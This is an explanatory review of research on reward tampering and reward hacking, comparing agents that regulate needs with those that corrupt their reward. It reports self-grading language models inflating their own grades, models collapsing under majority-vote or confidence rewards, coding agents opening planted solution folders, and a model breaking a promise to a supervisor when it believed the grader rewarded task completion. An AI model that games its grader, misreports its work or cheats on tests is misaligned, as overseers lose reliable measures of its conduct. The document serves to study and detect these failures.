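The agents with the reset learned very little. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and with seven actions the maximum is 1.946. In DoorKey, the median agent with the reset finished with an entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting, so it was still acting almost at random. Without the reset, the medians ranged from 0.07 to 1.14. Agents with the reset got as far as the key in 73–92% of episodes but unlocked the door in only 14–17%.

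The agents also did not reset their needs compulsively, like a rat that can't leave a lever. An agent choosing at random would reset its needs on 14% of steps. The trained agents did so on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27% or 19% at the faster rate. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper. Even so, the agents' needs stayed low, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from their needs.

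Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random resets its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it already gets nearly all the reward the needs can provide. Picking up the key just after a reset relieves almost nothing, so the agent loses the hints that guided other agents to the door. Normalisation may make this worse, because the frequent small gains from resetting set the scale against which the learner weighs the rare reward for reaching the goal.

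Some such extra harm seems necessary to explain the results. Losing the hints should only return an agent to the level of the task reward alone, which was 11 runs in 20, but the agents with the reset did much worse.

Half of the 80 agents had reached the goal by step 27,344 of two million, and all but one reached it eventually. But 77 of the agents that reached it still ended in failure, and only 7 of those had partly learned the task before getting worse. Most of the 77 reached the goal by accident and learned nothing from it.

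### What a small price did

Metoyer next charged the agents for each reset, with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Resets per 100 steps (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 |

On the small grid, the best policy stops resetting when the penalty per reset exceeds 0.0114. With a penalty of 0.01, PPO reset about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, and usually failed the task. With a penalty of 0.1, every agent solved the task, although 7 of the 20 still reset their needs at least once per episode. They learned more slowly than agents that had no reset.

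Metoyer did not expect this result. In predictions written before each round of training, Metoyer estimated that with a penalty of 0.1, about 17 of 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. Of the paper's 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. Metoyer had expected growing needs to speed up learning by putting the agent under time pressure, but the benefit came from the one-off rewards for the key and the door. Metoyer also expected agents in KeyCorridor to keep picking up the key for reward, but they did so only early in training and then almost always stopped. Reporting the failed predictions makes the positive results more believable, though readers have only Metoyer's word for when the predictions were written.

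The experiments are limited mainly because they cover only two simple worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. PPO gives agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and Metoyer never varied it. Since the agents that failed were acting almost at random, a different bonus might have changed the result. Agents could also use the reset at every step, which is more access than most real systems would give.

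### When the same reset would be regulation

Resetting the needs counts as tampering only because of what these needs stand for. A thirsty mouse's need is a shortage of water, and that shortage is the target variable. If a mouse had an action that set its real water deficit to zero, it could use that action instead of drinking whenever it was thirsty and stay healthy.

In Metoyer's agents, the need to open only represents progress towards the door, and setting it to zero leaves the door locked. The program is tampering, whereas the mouse would be regulating itself, even though the reward equation and the reset's effect on the need are the same in both cases. A mouse would be doing what the program does if it quieted its thirst neurons while it was still dehydrated.

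A limited reward also gives less protection when the need is only a stand-in for the task. The limit keeps tampering from yielding more reward than the task does, but an agent can reach the limit without doing any of the task. When the need is itself the target, an agent that has collected all the available relief has finished the job.

### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) made an earlier attempt to produce addiction in a program, using the game Snake. The snake grows by one square for each seed it eats and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that is worth k times as much as a seed but lengthens the snake by u squares, which makes the rest of the game harder.

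The paper starts from Redish's model, but its drug is just a large reward with a delayed cost. It adds no surge that learning can't cancel, and a snake that eats it is not interfering with its reward channel. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that would be enough to make the agent addicted:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

Here n is the width of the board and L is the snake's starting length. They write that their third experiment, with k = 6 and u = 8, meets this condition, but it does not. With γ = 0.9, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. With an 8-by-8 board and a snake of 4 squares, the right side is 60. To meet the condition, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. Their other condition requires u to be larger than k, so one fruit would have to add at least 56 squares to the snake, on a board with only 60 free squares.

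The experiment didn't meet the condition, so it didn't test the theory. Addiction could still occur, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. They also scored worse than agents for which the drug did nothing, though this may only be because long snakes are hard to steer.

### Language models that grade themselves

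Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best policy under three assumptions. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has a tampering action that gives a reward of 1 in every state, and that honest work gives an average reward of at most r, where r is less than 1. Their dominance lemma shows that tampering is then better than honest work in every state, by at least 1 − r.

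If r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, an agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it works honestly for one step and then goes back to tampering, it gets at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Each honest step reduces the agent's return from that step onward by at least 0.2, whatever the value of γ.

The lemma doesn't cover Metoyer's agents, because their reset stops giving reward once the needs are low. It covers a language model that writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. The best policy is to give a grade of 1 every time. But the lemma doesn't imply that the answers will get worse. A correct answer graded 1 earns the same reward as nonsense graded 1, so the reward no longer favors any answer over another.

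Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was an outside grade based on the correct answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward ignored its grade.
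- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The model graded itself in both the honest and the selfgrade conditions, so comparing them shows the effect of control over the reward. When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the outside score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the model's average grade minus its average accuracy. Inflation in the selfgrade condition was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore appeared without any incentive, and control over the reward added about 0.37. The outside score for summaries counts overlap with a reference text, so a good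 summary in different words scores low, and some of the apparent overconfidence may come from this harsh scoring.

Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in the selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. This may be because it could already do the sums and nothing in the reward made it stop. That explanation is more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up, because accuracy earned no reward in this condition.

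Much of the inflation in these models went away when their grades no longer affected their reward. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people use it.

### Learning from one's own confidence

Other researchers use subtler signals from the model itself, hoping to train it without correct answers, which are expensive to collect. One such signal is self-certainty. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and before each one it assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

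self-certainty = −(1/V) × the sum of ln(V × p) over all tokens

In a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the tokens are equally likely, 0.51 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 when they are 99% and 1%. The reward for an answer is the average self-certainty over its tokens. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the method relies on the model being more certain when it is right.

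In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way on mathematics problems. The table shows their accuracy on a separate test, MATH500.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 53.2% | 67.0% |

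Much of the early gain came from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B put 67 of its 496 answers in the wrong format, and after 20 steps only 3. Ignoring format, the number of right answers hardly changed, from 291 to 289, and by step 40 it had fallen. Zhang and colleagues report 235 right answers at that step, but they seem to have swapped two columns, since their own breakdown adds up to 261, which also matches the accuracy of 52.6%.

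They attribute the decline to overconfidence, noting that the models used words like "wait" and "but" less often. These words often mark a return to an earlier step in the reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, most of the drop in these words had happened by step 20, when accuracy was highest, so it can't fully explain the decline.

The decline can be much steeper. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same collection of problems with the same reward. Accuracy fell from 73.4% at step 30 to 0% by step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. They used half as many problems per step as Zhang and colleagues, among other differences, so the speed of the collapse probably depends on such settings. They also found that the mathematics model, which was still improving when Zhang and colleagues stopped at step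 80, eventually declines.

Simple repairs didn't help. When Lu and colleagues discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers at random, accuracy still fell from about 73% to 0%, 3% and 15%, respectively, by the end of training. When they rewarded only the two most certain answers out of eight, accuracy peaked at 76% and ended at 6%.

Their own method also uses self-certainty but applies a stricter test. It sorts the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten levels of this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. It rewards an answer only if that answer beats at least three quarters of the others, where beating another answer means having higher certainty at eight or more of the ten levels. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average over twelve tests rose from 39.2% to 45.3%, slightly below its peak of 46.6%. But training lasted only 115 steps, too few to tell whether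 the method prevents the collapse or postpones it.

### Learning from a majority vote

A model can also learn from agreement among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave every attempt that matched it a reward of 1.

At first this worked well. When the model trained on a large set of competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as in training with the correct answers, and peaked after 400–600 steps at roughly double the starting level. Then accuracy collapsed, just as the model's reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing more or less random text followed by almost the same final answer for every question.

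Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving the same answer every time is an ideal policy under this reward. A model that gets a problem right in 24 of 32 attempts receives an average reward of 0.75, but one that answers "0" all 32 times receives an average reward of 1.

Researchers usually call this reward hacking, but it also fits the definition of reward tampering, because the vote is part of the calculation that produces the reward. A model that makes all its votes agree has changed the answers it is graded against. However, its votes had determined those answers from the start. Its mathematics improved for several hundred steps and later got worse, although its influence over the reward and the rules stayed the same.

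He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens on the way. Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability p. If training continued until the model had fully adapted to the current vote, the new probability would be

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β measures how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then to 0.83 and then to 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that a majority-vote reward drives a model towards the answer it already found most likely, whether or not that answer is right.

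He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer.

This explains the early gains, since a model that is usually right becomes right more reliably. It doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. Under that assumption, if the majority was right on 60% of the training problems at the start, accuracy on them should climb to 60% and stay there. It can fall to almost nothing only if the majority answers change, and Shafayat and colleagues' point that a constant answer earns full reward explains why they would.

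### What slows or prevents the collapse

He and colleagues compared five rewards based on votes or confidence. All of them raised accuracy at first, but they found no settings that permanently prevented collapse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. How each reward failed depended on its formula. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

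The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. Training on just 32 problems improved its results on other tests, even though the majority answer to those problems was almost always wrong. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model too little to damage its general ability. With so few problems, a model can also reach full agreement by memorising an answer to each, and it gains less by giving them all the same answer.

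The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, could improve at mathematics and science with weak or missing answer keys. Llama models generally could not, but one of them could after the researchers gave it extra training on mathematics and on worked reasoning.

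In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model acted as its own evaluator and earned reward when it answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy rose and later dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the problems prevented the drop in accuracy.

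Self-evaluation can also work without being given correct answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained models on a puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them. They then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising throughout. The model controlled its own reward here too, but whether a calculation reaches the target doesn't depend on the model's confidence or how often it repeats itself.

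## Tests that could tell regulation from tampering

No accepted test distinguishes self-regulation from reward tampering in an unfamiliar agent, and each of the seven tests below misclassifies some cases. The tests combine interventions from the experiments already described, most of which researchers designed to answer other questions.

### Seven tests

1. Measure the target. A researcher records the target variable with an instrument that the agent can't influence. If the agent is regulating, the target improves along with the reward signal. If it is tampering, only the signal improves. Thirsty mice that drink salty water fail this test, even though they are merely mistaken.

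2. Break the link. The act goes on producing the signal, but the researcher stops it from affecting the target and gives the agent time to find out. A regulating agent then gives the act up, and a tampering one continues. An agent that can't learn, such as one of Grove and colleagues' mice with silenced dopamine neurons, will probably continue too.

3. Meet the need. The researcher supplies what the agent lacks by another route, such as a tube into the stomach. A regulating agent should stop. A tampering agent should carry on, like the mice that did not slow down when pressing for laser stimulation. But an animal fattening up for winter also goes on eating after a full meal.

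4. Raise the price. The researcher attaches a cost to the act, such as extra lever presses or a shock. A regulating agent should pay as much as the act is worth to the target, while a tampering agent's limit should have nothing to do with the target. Without a figure for that worth, the result is easy to misread. A starving mouse might put up with shocks for food, whereas all 20 of Metoyer's agents did their task once each reset cost 0.1.

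5. Offer an alternative. The agent gets another way to serve the target, at no greater cost. A regulating agent should be willing to take it, and a tampering agent should ignore it. Rats that chose sugar over cocaine would pass if the target is energy, although they would probably have chosen calorie-free saccharin too.

6. Check the prediction error. Once the agent has learned what the act brings, the researcher measures its average error. This should be zero under regulation, and above zero if a drug adds a surge that learning can't cancel. A program that writes a reward of 100 into its own memory passes, because it soon expects 100.

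7. Remove access. The researcher takes the act away and watches the setpoint and the rest of the agent's behaviour. If the agent was regulating, the setpoint stays put and the target may suffer. If it was tampering, the setpoint drifts back and the agent returns to things it had dropped. Someone who had got used to less salt, and then had to eat in a canteen that salts everything, would also drift back, although the original shift was healthy.

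### Two robots with the same habit

Most of these tests may reveal little, as an invented example shows. Two robots each leak 1 unit of coolant a minute. A gauge in each robot reports how much is missing, and an action's reward is the amount by which it lowers the reading. Every ten minutes, each robot rewards itself by pressing a button, which lowers the reading from 10 to 0 and earns 10, minus a penalty of 1 for the press. One robot's button pumps in 10 units from a reserve, while the other's shifts the gauge's zero by 10 and adds no coolant.

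A scale that neither robot can influence weighs each tank once an hour. The refilling robot updates its estimate of the value of a press only at these weighings, moving it halfway towards the amount of coolant that a press actually added. The resetting robot learns only from the gauge. The target variable is the coolant level.

| Test | Refilling robot | Resetting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the target | Never more than 10 units short | 300 units short after five hours |
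| Break the link | Gives up the button after four weighings | Keeps pressing |
| Meet the need: someone adds 10 units | Skips one press | Skips one press |
| Raise the price | Stops once a press costs more than 10 | Stops once a press costs more than 10 |
| Offer an alternative: a hose that adds 10 units at a cost of 0.5 | Switches to the hose | Switches to the hose |
| Check the prediction error | Zero | Zero |
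| Remove access for an hour | Reading climbs to 60; six presses on return, then the old rhythm | Reading climbs to 60; six presses on return, then the old rhythm |

An engineer breaks the link for the refilling robot by closing the pipe from the reserve while still making the gauge drop by 10 at each press. The robot's estimate falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, at which point a press no longer seems worth the penalty of 1. The resetting robot's button has never added coolant, and this has never stopped the robot from pressing it.

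The other five tests don't separate the robots because both respond to the gauge in the same way. Breaking the link tells them apart only because the refilling robot also learns from the scale. Without the scale, it would keep pressing after the pipe closed, even though it had kept its tank full until then.

Measuring the target and breaking the link therefore reveal different things, and both are worth doing. The mice that drank salty water failed the measurement but later changed their choice, as one would expect from a mistake. The resetting robot fails the measurement too, but it wouldn't change its choice. A refilling robot without a scale passes the measurement but also wouldn't change, so its good behaviour depends on an accurate gauge.

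### Two ways to misread the results

Metoyer counted how often agents tampered, labelling an agent a tamperer if it reset its needs at least once per episode and a looper if it did so more than five times. All 80 DoorKey agents with the reset earned both labels. An agent choosing at random would too, so the labels mostly show that the episodes were long, as Metoyer acknowledges. For the same reason, it means little that the result would have a probability of less than one in 10²⁴ if each agent had an even chance of earning a label.

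Comparing an agent's use of an action with chance can mislead, because an agent that has learned its task avoids useless actions. A better baseline is how often the same agent uses the action in a world where it does nothing. In one of Metoyer's four settings, agents used the action almost as often when it had no effect (8.1% of steps) as when it reset their needs (9.6%). In the other three settings, they used the ineffective action on less than 2% of steps, so the reset clearly mattered there.

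The measured effect also depends on whether resets are counted per episode or per step. When Metoyer raised the penalty for a reset from 0 to 0.1, resets per episode fell by 99%, from 38.6 to 0.36. But the median episode also shrank from 635 steps to 35 because the agents now finished the puzzle, and resets per step fell by about 84%. Tests of self-grading also need a baseline in which grades bring no reward, because Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades for summaries even then.

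The other common mistake is to judge an agent without working out what the best policy would do. At the slower growth rate, the best routes Metoyer found reset the needs once on 143 of 200 DoorKey layouts and twice on the other 57, then solved the puzzle, so zero resets would be the wrong standard. An observer who skipped this calculation would probably also wrongly blame the reward when agents gave up the task.

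The calculation has to cover enough policies. Metoyer also checked a setting without the reset, in which the needs grew by 1/20 per step. On 35 of 200 layouts, the shortest route to the goal earned no more than 0.75, the most any agent could earn without solving the puzzle, so it seemed that giving up might earn as much or more. When Metoyer allowed the agent to drop the key and pick it up again on the way, every layout had a solution that earned at least 0.97.

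### A simulated world with movable rewards

In most simulations, reward reaches the agent through a channel it can't alter, so tampering can't occur. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world that also contains a base block and an offset block. It reads its reward as the distance between the two blocks along one axis.

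Suppose the base stands at 0 and the platform places the offset block at 1 to deliver a reward of 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, it reads a reward of 6, but only until the platform delivers the next one. If it pushes the base to −5, it also reads 6, and every later reward is 5 too high because the platform still positions the offset block relative to the base's original position.

The platform calculates the true score from the simulation, which the agent can neither see nor alter. It also compares each reward it delivers with the reward the agent reads. Researchers can therefore measure the target and the corruption separately.

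*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) reports experiments on the platform, and Kumar and colleagues summarise them. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. An agent that learned by copying demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. At each step, a third agent received a score for each action it considered and took the highest-scoring one. It collected apples until it happened to get within reach of a block, then picked it up and carried it around. This agent had never planned to tamper, which suggests that short-sightedness prevents tampering only while an agent has no immediate opportunity to do it.

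Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in order. An agent exploring at random will sometimes knock a block over. They recommend comparing an agent's corruption and true score with those of a baseline agent.

An agent may also leave its feedback alone because it hasn't discovered that it can tamper with it. Kumar and colleagues' agents never discovered this when the blocks were too far from the apples. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". A design that tampers in REALab is unsafe to use where tampering is possible, but a design that passes may still tamper elsewhere. For instance,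 an automated assistant has to interact with the person who rates it, whereas a REALab agent can do its whole job without noticing the blocks.

### Detecting tampering without seeing the outcome

Outside a simulation, people often can't see the true outcome and have to rely on measurements that an agent might corrupt. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to study this problem. In the simplest, short Python programs act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three checks report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a list of the contents. In one program, a robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and other code has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three checks come out positive even though the diamond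 is gone.

A detector can learn from easy examples, where the checks are always right, and from harder ones, where it gets the check results but no label saying whether they are right. It must then score real successes higher than faked ones. Roger and colleagues measure how often a randomly chosen real success outscores a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

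Some of the methods use the internal activity of a language model that has learned to predict the checks. In one, researchers start with cases where the checks disagree, which suggests that something interfered with at least one of them. They train a simple classifier to recognise the trace these cases leave in the model's activity, then look for the same trace in cases where all the checks agree.

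This method did best on a dataset of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors instead, but it was still far from perfect. Some detectors trained on the easy stories scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to score the fakes higher than the real cases. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true labels. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct, the simple baselines did better than the new methods.

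The researchers and GPT-4 wrote the tampering into the examples in these datasets, so no agent learned to tamper. The approach also needs cases in which the measurements are known to be right. In an animal experiment, these could be recordings from before the animal had access to the drug or the laser.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. A detector learned what the model's activity looked like on easy questions with correct answers, then flagged unusual activity on hard ones. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best detector averaged 0.94 with Mistral 7B but 0.79 with Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked for every model and task. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob. Detection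 mostly became harder when the researchers added more names, so some of the earlier success had probably come from spotting "Alice".

### Hidden tests and planted shortcuts

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer benchmarks that test agents at work, measures the target with tests hidden from the agent. A coding agent sees tests that check each feature of a program separately, while the hidden tests combine the features as a user would. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap as its measure of reward hacking. But unintentional bugs would also produce a gap, especially where features interact, and smaller models presumably write more bugs.

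*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes detecting hacking directly by planting a shortcut and automatically logging its use. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied this to 89 programming and computer-administration tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They left a folder with each task's solution and tests where the agent could find it, and monitored the files. Reading a leaked solution is reward gaming rather than tampering, since the grader still works as designed. To test for tampering, researchers could plant an editable grader in the same way.

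OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks with no warning, 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, and 0% with an instruction not to open solutions or tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% when the instruction named the folder. The actual cheating rates could be higher, because the monitors detect only the planted shortcut.

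However, the rates without a warning are hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they reproduce only describes the contents. In one run without a warning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. An agent that reports its shortcut is very different from one that hides it, but the log records both the same way.

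A single benchmark also doesn't show how prone a model is to cheating in general. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in the first, where a model can pass only by violating its instructions, and on at most 2% in the second. Of the four, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark but least often on the first of these two.

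### Finding out what an agent aims at

Separating reward from the goal it usually tracks can show what an agent was pursuing, which a log of its actions does not. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing a language model's beliefs rather than its surroundings. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a programming task, between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

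The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability-focused training that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from a lower rate in the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. That copy usually kept its promise even though it believed the leadership preferred that it finish.

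The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In a preliminary version, they described only one party's preference. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. When the documents described conflicting preferences, the researchers could correctly identify whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

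A model that follows its grader has not tampered with anything, but it resembles the refilling robot without its scale, which does its job only while the gauge is right. Some models also recognise this kind of experiment. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. A good result may therefore show only that the model recognised the test.

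*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) generalises the idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the other side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead and the mouse learns this, it starts heading left.

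The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the researchers make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies an agent's decisions and goals.

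For reward tampering, an experimenter could apply the method to the two chess programs described earlier, one of which values the board and the other its sensor's report. The experimenter disconnects the sensor so that it always reports a draw, makes sure both programs have this information, and then changes the rules about which positions win. The program that values the board should change its play. The other has no reason to, because it can no longer affect the report.

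The proof assumes that researchers can measure and set every relevant variable, and that the agent always responds with the best available policy. Metoyer's agents, for instance, would break the second assumption. A fixed system also can't adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore include the process that created the system, since a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. For a trained program, this means repeating the training, which may be very expensive.

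### Who names the target?

The main objection to these methods is that nearly all of them require somebody to name the target variable in advance and measure it where the agent can't interfere. Without both, there is nothing to compare the reward signal with. But if people could do both, they could reward the agent for the target itself, and there would be much less to worry about.

A measurement can be good enough for an occasional test but impractical as a reward, which the objection overlooks. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and quietly changes its profit formula to inflate the result. Selling everything would reveal, for instance, that assets listed at $1 million fetch only $10, but a firm that did this regularly would lose a lot of money. SpecBench's tests have a similar limit, because they would stop being hidden if agents trained on them. Such checks work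 only if the agent can't tell when they are coming, which is harder to ensure with models that recognise tests.

When no single measurement is secure, several imperfect ones may be enough, because an agent then has to corrupt all of them consistently. If it fails, the measurements disagree, and Roger and colleagues' best method for the stories uses this disagreement. But two of their four datasets contain no strong evidence of failed attempts, and a capable agent might not leave any either.

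Naming the target is the harder part. Researchers can name several candidates and report a result for each. For a rat on cocaine, the candidates might include steady dopamine and health. This is practical for animals, whose needs people understand fairly well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motives, but that it is much less clear what drives, if any, a language model has.

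Causal tests can infer what an agent pursues from its behaviour, but that need not be what its reward signal is for, so the researcher still has to name the target. For a rat that defends a raised dopamine setpoint, the tests would show only that it pursues dopamine, which was already known. The inference also depends on how the researcher describes the situation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even what it means for a mouse to intend to eat cheese is open to negotiation.

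The objection is strongest when the target is a person's own wishes. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might steer the user towards addictive games, because a user who wants little else is easier to predict and to please. The ratings would rise, and the user would tell a researcher that they were satisfied. Kumar and colleagues take the target to be what the user would have wanted without the assistant's influence. A researcher could record the user's wishes at the start, or follow similar people who never had the assistant. But people also change their minds for good reasons, such as sound advice, and both methods would count those changes as damage.
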